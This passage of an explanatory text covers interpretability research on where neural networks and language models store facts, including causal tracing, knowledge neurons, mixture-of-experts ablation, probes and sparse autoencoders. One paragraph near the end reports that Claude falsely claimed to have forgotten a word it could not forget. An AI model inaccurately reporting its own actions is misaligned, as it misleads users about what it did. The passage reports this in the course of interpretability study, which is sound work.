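| One of two identical detectors, either of which is enough | Yes | Yes | None |
| A detector with no outgoing connections | Yes | Perhaps | None |
| A neuron that is always on and that every answer needs | No | Perhaps | All answers fail |

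The same questions apply to *knowledge neurons*, which researchers link to particular facts in language models.

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates how many things each concept cell in the human brain responds to, and how many of these cells respond to each thing. It uses recordings of 1,425 units, each treated as one neuron, from 11 patients who looked at pictures of people, landmarks and other things.

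If a cell responds to one picture in 100, the most likely explanation, without other evidence, is that it responds to about 1% of everything the person can recognize, or 200 objects for someone who recognizes 20,000. A cell that responds to only one object could produce the same recording, but researchers would rarely find one. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, so if each unit responded to just one of 20,000 objects, researchers would see any response in only about one session in five. They actually found an average of 7.9 responsive units per session.

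Waydo and colleagues combined the data from all the sessions, initially assuming that any response rate was equally likely. They concluded that a cell most likely responds to between 0.2% and 1% of stimuli. At 0.54%, one of their main estimates, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. The cells are therefore highly selective, but they are far from matching objects one to one.

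These figures depend on some doubtful assumptions. The model assumes that every neuron has the same response rate. At a rate of 0.54%, it predicts 15.9 responsive units in an average session, twice the number found. Some of the silent units may have had a different function, and when Waydo and colleagues left out half of them, the estimate rose to 0.9%. Other biases make the estimate too high, because electrodes miss neurons that never fire and the patients saw especially familiar people and places. The cells might also signal that something is familiar or recent. In that case, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, but a typical picture would still activate millions of neurons.

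Later recordings are also consistent with selective cells working in groups. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that neurons responded, on average, to 1% to 3% of the pictures shown. One neuron fired 45% of its spikes in a session in response to a picture of Stonehenge, and the rest were spread over 11 other pictures and the gaps between trials. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units while 25 patients viewed 100 images from ten categories. Their classifiers could use the pattern across many units to identify the category of images left out of training. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* also reports that groups of neurons represent visual categories in a distributed way. A region can therefore have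 cells that are selective for Stonehenge while it represents a category such as landmarks across many cells.

### Selectivity and importance

Recordings can't show whether a selective neuron affects behavior. In artificial networks, researchers can test this by *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network and measuring the effect. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with networks that sort images into classes. They scored each unit by the formula

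*selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)*

where *μ_max* is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and *μ_rest* is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. That relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but they tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as edges.

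They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. As they disabled more units at random, these networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones. Memorized items may therefore depend more on particular units than general rules do, but the experiment doesn't show that any single unit held a single item.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to a few classes. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, a drop from 80% to 30% accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The paper reports that disabling one unit often seriously damaged accuracy on some classes, and that a unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. The effect on individual classes is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know whether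 a unit matters to one building.

Ablating units one at a time also misses the second neuron in the table above, because its duplicate takes over. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that this reliance on single units could explain why earlier studies disagreed. They add that disabling a unit in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units, so they penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the results: the networks didn't need class-selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. An inspector who checks every neuron and finds none for the Eiffel Tower therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent it.

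## Where a language model keeps its facts

Ablation tests on image classifiers showed that a selective unit may not be important. Researchers have used similar tests to find where language models store particular facts. The first studies, on older, smaller models, seemed to trace single facts to a few layers or even a few neurons. Tests on newer models support only part of those findings.

### From "Tower" to "Paris"

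A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Suppose, for simplicity, that "The Eiffel Tower is in" has five tokens. A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each position, and each layer updates the vector *x* there by adding two others:

*x_new = x_old + a + m*

The *attention* layer computes *a* from the vectors at this position and earlier ones, so it can move information forward through the text. The *feed-forward* layer, also called an MLP, computes *m* from the vector at this position alone. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

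The model therefore has to produce "Paris" at the position of "in", two positions after the building's name ends. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how this happens in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They used about 1,200 facts that each model completed correctly. First they blocked attention from the final position to the *subject* (what the fact is about), over several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information from words like "is in" therefore reaches the final position before information about the tower does.

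Before that transfer, the model builds up information at the subject's last token, here "Tower", in a step that Geva and colleagues call *subject enrichment*. They compared the vector at this position with the vocabulary, as the model does at its output, and listed the 50 best matches. They then counted how many of these, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to close to half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "suit". Canceling the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share by about 88%, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30%. In the example, "Tower" comes before "is in", so the model has to load many properties at once, with no indication of which one the sentence will require.

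Attention layers then extract the fact that the sentence needs. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 cases, at least one attention layer added a vector to the final position that matched the answer better than any other token. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th among the matches for the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the top match. Attention layers may also store some of the knowledge. Each layer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, and in 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of a single head linked the subject's name to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, and the heads with the most links held hundreds each.

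Comparing an intermediate layer's vector with the output vocabulary gives only an approximate reading, especially in early layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) nonetheless supports the general route. In every language model it tested, it found an early site at the subject's tokens and a later one at the final token. In models that add image input to a language model, it found only the late site active, and it argues that these models can't use the early feed-forward layers that the underlying language model uses for recall. Such a model might therefore locate the Eiffel Tower correctly from its name but not from a photograph.

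### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has the form of a memory with keys and values:

*FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V*

Each neuron has a *key*, the weights that determine which inputs activate it, and a *value*, the vector it adds to the output when active. Suppose the vector at "Tower" matches the keys of three neurons with strengths 2, 1 and −1. If *f* is ReLU, the third neuron stays off and the layer outputs *2v₁ + v₂*.

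To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of these neurons from a 16-layer model with 4,096 per layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students in the field to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as passages that end in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

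The experiment found less separation between neurons than the word "memory" suggests. The average neuron had 3.6 patterns, and the published examples are kinds of text, not individual facts. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it, so the layer's contribution usually came from the sum of its neurons. The key-value description explains how the layer computes, and doesn't imply that each fact has its own neuron. Researchers still use it, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with a newer method for splitting activity into features.

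### Four neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured how much a small change in the activation affected the probability of "Dublin", then combined these measurements into a score for the neuron's total contribution.

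They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score. Some of these might respond to the wording instead of the fact, so they repeated the procedure with several differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that most prompts shared. This left an average of 4.13 *knowledge neurons* per fact. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

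The figure of about four neurons depends partly on the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of prompts that had to agree until the average number of neurons for each relation fell between two and five. The effects are also modest. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 80%, a 29% reduction leaves it at about 57%, still higher than any other answer. Two facts with the same relation also shared 1.23 neurons on average, although facts with different relations shared almost none. If the same held for landmarks, disabling the neurons for the Eiffel Tower's location would often affect the model's recall of the Louvre's location too.

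In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar, testing whether BERT chose "this" or "these" to match a noun. The method identified one neuron for singular words and another for plural words, and by their measures these were about as localized as the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected. It also made the model less likely to predict "scattered", which usually accompanies a plural noun but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron seemed to reflect which words occur together rather than the rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

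Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. This conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. A layer could well store both grammar and facts, so finding grammar there doesn't show that facts are elsewhere. Their results do weaken the case for calling a neuron a "knowledge neuron". A neuron that makes "Paris" more likely after "Eiffel Tower" may reflect only that the two names often occur together. An inspector can't tell from its score whether it is involved in other uses of the fact, such as working out which country the tower is in.

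### Damaging a run and repairing it

Knowledge neurons come from measuring small changes to a normal run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead broke the model's recall and looked for the part that would repair it. Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally, and the researchers save every internal vector. Suppose "Paris" gets a probability of 90%.
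2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and "Paris" falls to, say, 10%.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, for example the one at "Tower" after layer 15. If "Paris" rises to 50%, that vector has an *indirect effect* of 40 points, out of a *total effect* of 80.

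Repeating the third run for each layer and position produces a map of where restoring a clean vector recovers the correct answer. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The average total effect was 18.6 points, and restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of them. Vectors near the output at the final token also had strong effects, as expected, because by then the model has nearly finished computing its answer. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the early site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

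Restoring a vector can rescue the answer even if its layer did not recall the fact. The restored vector at "Tower" contains everything that earlier layers have added there, and it might only identify the building for later layers. To test this, the researchers restored a vector while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that the feed-forward layers in between turn the identity of the subject into facts about it. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such contrast.

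From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject at its last token and that attention later copies them to the end of the sentence. They tested this by rewriting facts in one such layer with an editing method called ROME. Their hypothesis assigns facts to particular layers, but not to particular weights within a layer. They treat a layer's second weight matrix, *W*, as a shared table that should satisfy *W·k ≈ v* for many key-value pairs. The key *k* for the Eiffel Tower is a pattern over all the neurons in the layer rather than a single neuron. In GPT-2 XL, the table has about ten million weights, which all the layer's facts share.

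Knowledge neurons and causal tracing also point to different layers. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, whereas tracing points to the middle of GPT-2 XL. Besides using different models, the two methods concern different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues examined the blank, where BERT produces the answer, while tracing found its early site at the subject's name. The methods may have picked up two stages of the same process. Niu and colleagues add that the clear division into an early and a late site disappears for grammar and for many individual facts, so a map averaged over many facts may not fit the one an inspector cares about.

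### Do newer models have the same site?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models from several families, using 100 facts that the model completed correctly. GPT and Llama models followed the earlier pattern. In models from the Qwen family, including a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had the larger effect. But corrupting those same layers barely reduced the effect. The researchers suspected that this method hadn't fully suppressed attention, so they canceled the layers' output completely, and report that this confirmed the importance of attention.

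A later paper, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found a smaller role for attention. It traced facts in four models, including one from the Qwen family and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in masked words using text on both sides. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by feed-forward layers. Early attention made a secondary contribution in Qwen and in Dream, whose training started from Qwen's weights. The site was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that the models predicted with similar confidence, which suggests that their recall is more spread out. Attention thus seems to matter more for recall in Qwen than in GPT-2, but it probably does not replace the feed-forward layers.

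### Several routes to one answer

A layer, like a neuron, may have duplicates that can do its job. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested this with 2,000 facts per model in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They first tested when the model finishes processing the subject. They copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, so that no later layer could add to them, and looked for the earliest layer they could copy from and still get the right answer. On average this was around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

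They then tried to skip layers on the way there. For a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they gave the skipped layers vectors from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. The shortest routes they found used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of the routes in Llama and more than three quarters in Qwen skipped at least one layer, so the layers used to recall a fact don't have to be next to one another.

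When the search could also use later layers, it found a second route for about 80% of the facts in both models. These routes were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, joining the start of one route to the end of the other still gave the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because a necessary layer might store no part of the fact and only convert the subject's vector into a form the next layer can use. They also acknowledge that the second routes may be unused remnants of training, since the experiment shows that these routes can work, but not that the model normally uses them. The second routes also ended several layers later when the test left out the misleading vectors from another subject. Even so, an inspector who disables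 one layer at a time could miss an important layer, because another route could compensate for its loss.

Routes can also operate together. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as additive, with several mechanisms contributing to one answer. In the residual stream, such contributions simply add up. With invented scores, the recall of the tower's location might look like this:

| Possible next word | Score from "Eiffel Tower" | Score from "is in" | Total |
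|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| iron | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The tower's name promotes "Paris" and "iron" equally, and "is in" promotes "Paris" and "Rome" equally. Only the two together single out "Paris". An inspector looking for a single component that contains the answer would find two that contribute to it. The experiments on GPT-2 partly fit this description. Attention layers promoted the right answer at the final position in 68.2% of cases and feed-forward layers in 31.3%, with some overlap.

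### Mixtures of experts

Many recent large models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, which replaces each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones called *experts*. A *router* selects a few experts for each token, so only a small part of the model is active at a time. If each expert specialized in certain facts, an inspector could look for a fact by seeing which experts the router selects.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tried to locate knowledge in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models have 128 selectable experts in each mixture layer and select eight per token. The researchers asked the models obscure questions in 12 to 42 languages, because a model often answers a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, they looked for experts that the router weighted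 more heavily when the answer was right. They excluded experts that were prominent in many questions, since those probably did general work, and kept at most 25.

They then disabled the selected experts, about 20 out of 5,760 in GLM and 17 out of 6,144 in Qwen, and asked again:

| Experts disabled | Correct answers lost, GLM | Correct answers lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
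| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row matters most because if the experts helped to answer factual questions in general, disabling the ones selected for a different question would have done similar damage. Most of the selected experts were unique to one question. They were also spread throughout the model's layers rather than concentrated in a few middle ones.

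More than half of the correct answers stayed correct, however, and in GLM only 69 of 381 questions became impossible to answer in any language. Disabling experts also turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can reach an answer by another route, and suspect that it reached some of the answers that stayed correct this way. They caution that an expert may support some step in the retrieval without storing the fact.

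The method can only examine facts that a model recalls unreliably, and it worked markedly less well when the model was right in over 80% of the languages. These models presumably get the location of the Eiffel Tower right in almost every language, so the method would be unable to locate that fact. The researchers think that models store such facts more redundantly, but nobody has tested this directly yet.

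Experts may also specialize in kinds of fact. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) cites evidence that experts in an earlier Qwen model specialize in associations such as countries with capitals or people with birthplaces. Such an expert would be local to a relation, so disabling the one for capitals would affect the model's recall of many capitals at once. This is consistent with the results for single questions, because that study excluded experts that were prominent in many of its questions.

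### Facts that work in one direction

All these experiments are designed to find where a model stores a fact, as if each fact were a single item. That is true of a knowledge graph, where one triple about the Eiffel Tower is enough to answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is in Paris?", but a language model may have to learn the two answers separately.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained a model on sentences that put a name before a description, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. When they then gave the model the description to continue, the right name was no more likely than a random word. The model had the same problem going from name to description when the training sentences put the description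 first. Because the celebrities were fictitious, the missing order couldn't have appeared elsewhere in the training data.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. Thousands of pages mention the Eiffel Tower before Paris and thousands mention Paris first, but a minor sculptor's name and birthplace may appear in only one order. They reduced the problem by also training the model on reversed text that kept names and other chosen phrases intact.

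The key-value account offers a natural explanation for one-way recall. If the subject's name forms the key and the answer is part of the value, a record that leads from the Eiffel Tower to Paris can't be used in reverse. But one-way recall isn't a general property of distributed storage, since the connections in a Hopfield network work equally in both directions. What a model learns also depends on its training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained partly to fill in blanks, got about 80% right on one reversed task, while Llama, which was trained only to continue text, got none right.

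A successful trace covers only one direction of a fact. Finding the layers that lead from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" doesn't locate whatever leads from "Paris" to "Eiffel Tower", and that reverse link may not exist. Likewise, an inspector who asks only "What is in Paris?" could miss a building that the model correctly places in Paris when asked about it by name.

### Layers, neurons and weights

At the scale of layers, factual recall is fairly local. Studies of several model families have found that much of it takes place at the subject's last token, in the early to middle layers, and that feed-forward layers usually account for most of it. These findings narrow recall to a region of the model rather than to a single layer that holds the fact. For current 8-billion-parameter models, the best estimates are that recall needs at least five to seven layers, often not adjacent, and that most facts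 can also be recalled by a second route. For mixture-of-experts models, even the region is uncertain, since the experts that matter for one question can be almost anywhere.

A small group of neurons can have an unusually large influence on one answer, but those neurons can't be used for that answer alone. Dai and colleagues drew on a collection of 27,738 facts. If the average of 4.13 neurons per fact held for the whole collection, storing it without sharing would take about 115,000 neurons, and BERT has only 36,864 in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron would therefore serve about three of those facts on average, and more in the top layers, where most knowledge neurons are. The collection contains only a fraction of what the model learned, and the same neurons also have to handle grammar.

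At the scale of individual weights, storage is distributed. The four or so knowledge neurons for a fact in BERT have about 6,000 weights of their own, and their input depends on all the earlier layers. The 20 experts for a question in GLM-4.5-Air are 0.3% of the model's experts, which would make the fact local by Goertzel's measure, but they contain more than 300 million weights. None of these studies has found a set of weights that stores the location of one building and nothing else.

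## Reading distributed activity as a list of features

Causal tracing can show which region of a language model is involved in recalling the Eiffel Tower's location, but not what the activity there represents. To interpret this activity, researchers can choose a property and test whether the activity contains information about it. They can also train a second network to split the activity into parts, then try to work out what each part means.

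### Testing for a named property

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To build one for "this text is about Paris", they run the network on texts that are about Paris and texts that aren't, and save one layer's activation vector *h* for each text. They look for weights *w* and a threshold *c* such that *w·h* is greater than *c* only for the texts about Paris. A simple choice for *w* is the average vector for the Paris texts minus the average for the others.

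Suppose a layer has two neurons. Two texts about Paris give activations of (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two other texts give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference, *w*, is (2, 1), and the point halfway between them gives a threshold of 5.5. The Paris texts score 7 and 9, and the others score 2 and 4. A new text with activations of (2.5, 1) scores 6, so the probe classifies it as about Paris. The same method works for a layer with thousands of neurons, even if none of them responds only to Paris.

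A successful probe shows that an inspector can recover the information from the activations, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else, such as French if all the Paris texts were in French.

A failed probe is ambiguous too, because the inspector may have chosen the wrong property. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) recounts a dispute about a network that plays Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black piece here" or "white piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose the value along one direction is 1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. Black pieces then have the value 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and white pieces have the reverse, so both average zero. A probe that compares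 averages would find no information about color in this direction, although anyone who knew whose turn it was could work out the color from it.

### Learning the list from the activations

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, without anyone having to name a property in advance. Researchers call the list a *dictionary* and each direction a feature. Because of superposition, the dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has numbers.

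The *encoder* calculates how active each feature is in the vector *x*:

*f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)*

Here *e_i* contains the encoder's weights for feature *i*, and *b_i* is an adjustable constant. The *decoder* then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

*x′ = c + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …*

where *d_i* is the direction of feature *i* and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

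*|x − x′|² + λ · (the sum over all i of f_i·|d_i|)*

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, so the loss is lower when the autoencoder reconstructs a vector with little total activation. The setting *λ* determines the balance between them.

Consider a layer of four neurons and a dictionary that has already learned five features. Four of them are the rotated directions for buildings that showed how the choice of axes affects a measurement of localization. The fifth stands for iron. If the current vector is (3, 3, 1, 1), all four neurons are active, but only two features are:

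| Feature | Direction | Match with (3, 3, 1, 1) | Constant *b* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Colosseum | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Louvre | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pantheon | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iron | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The decoder adds 4 times the tower's direction to 2 times the Louvre's and gets exactly (3, 3, 1, 1), with a total activation of 6. A dictionary that used the neurons as features would need activations of 3, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 8, so the penalty is lower for the description in terms of buildings.

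The direction for iron overlaps with both active features, which gives it a match of 3 even though iron is absent. Its constant of −3 cancels this false match. The same constant would reduce a genuine match of 4 to 1, unless the encoder's weights for iron were larger. The penalty also makes activations slightly too low, because it increases with their size. With *λ* at 0.1, full training would produce activations of 3.95 and 1.95 instead of 4 and 2.

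Some variants reduce these errors. A *JumpReLU* autoencoder leaves a match unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 3.5 for iron, it would set the false match of 3 to zero and keep the genuine match of 4. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest activations, which fixes the number of active features and makes the penalty unnecessary. It still needs a well-trained encoder, because with *k* = 2 and the raw matches in the table, it would keep the tower and iron and drop the Louvre.

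The resulting list is a local description of the activations. It doesn't make the model's weights local, because the autoencoder is a separate network and training it doesn't change the model. If an engineer deleted the tower's entry from the dictionary, the model would still output the tower's location. Subtracting the tower's direction from the activations might prevent this, but only while the intervention lasted.

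The dictionary also isn't a list of stored facts. Like the Atoms in an OpenCog map, active features for the Eiffel Tower and Paris don't specify that the tower is in Paris, and a fact may not show up if the current text doesn't evoke it.

### Millions of features in Claude

The method had worked on small models by 2023. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that it also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations and used fewer than 300 active features per token on average.

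Many features matched recognizable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to famous tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most of the sampled features did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

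The researchers tested whether the features affected the model's behavior by fixing the features' activations at artificial values. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for errors in code gave more precise evidence. Raising its activation made Claude predict an error message for correct code, and setting it far below zero made Claude predict the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

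The most active features weren't always the most important for an answer. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude an incomplete text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". The features with the highest average activation included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". A feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness had the largest effect on the answer "sad". Someone who inspects only the most active features could therefore describe the wording of a text and miss what determines the answer.

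The researchers also found it easier to check that a feature responds only to its concept than that it responds every time the concept appears. They could examine the texts that activated the bridge feature, but it is harder to find all the texts that should activate a feature, especially when its concept is abstract.

### Where the list goes wrong

If an autoencoder explains 65% of the variance, the remaining 35% could be noise, but it could also contain features that are rare or weakly active. Variance measures how much a part contributes to the size of the activations, which may have little to do with how much it affects the model's answer.

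Even a large dictionary can miss many concepts that a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features. Roughly 65% of those features were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them, which left only about 12 million working features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in text. By this pattern, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

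A list of features can contain information that no single feature represents. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the list had no separate feature for New York City, an inspector who searched only for one could wrongly conclude that the information was missing.

The size of the dictionary also affects which concepts seem to be single features. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Splitting makes it hard to tell which dictionary gives the model's own units, or whether the model has any.

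The training penalty can encourage splitting. Suppose the activation for the Eiffel Tower is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 that all Paris landmarks share and one of length 4 that belongs only to the tower. With one feature for each part, the total activation is 7. A single feature that points along their sum describes the same vector with an activation of 5, the diagonal of a 3-by-4 rectangle, so the penalty is smaller. Given enough entries, training therefore tends to give each common landmark a feature that includes its location.

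This can make a general feature unreliable. An "in Paris" feature may respond to a small church in Paris but not to the Eiffel Tower, whose own feature already includes being in Paris. David Chanin and colleagues called this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one of their examples, a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S didn't respond to "short", which had its own feature. An inspector who used the "in Paris" feature to list the Paris landmarks in a text could miss the Eiffel Tower.

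Two training runs can also produce different lists from the same activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of them matched between runs. A feature that appears in every run is less likely to be an accident of training, but one that appears only once could still be real, since each dictionary has room for only some of the model's concepts.

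### Simple probes as competitors

If a dictionary lists the properties that a model represents, its features should be good detectors of those properties. Several comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods did as well or better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on autoencoder features beat standard methods on some tasks, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

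Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes worked better than probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features, particularly for kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting named concepts and steering models with them, a simple difference of averages also detected concepts better than autoencoder features.

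These results are not very surprising, because a probe learns from labeled examples of the property that the test measures. It can also use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. An autoencoder has to represent everything in the activations with one list of features, and its training does not reward it for detecting harmful requests well.

Peng and colleagues answered the critics in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Templeton and colleagues had reported such a discovery a year earlier. They asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request while the word remains in its input, and Claude claimed that it had. Among the features active just before the answer, the researchers found one they hadn't expected, for internal conflict. When they set it to twice its maximum, Claude produced the word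 and explained that it couldn't forget it.

They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find their features. They couldn't interpret any of these probes from the texts that activated them most, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as intended. These results don't contradict the 2025 comparisons, which mostly trained probes on more examples.

The reply seems right that the tasks differ. If an inspector wants to know whether a model registers that a building is in Paris, a probe takes less work than a dictionary and is probably more accurate. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for can use a dictionary to find candidate features, then test them with a probe. Discovery is harder to evaluate, however, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features to check the dictionary against.

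### From features to circuits

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to another. Researchers trace these steps with a *transcoder*, a network related to the autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, while a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders in 2024 as wider substitutes for these layers, with only a few units active at a time. This lets an inspector follow one feature's influence on the next without going through thousands of mixed neurons.

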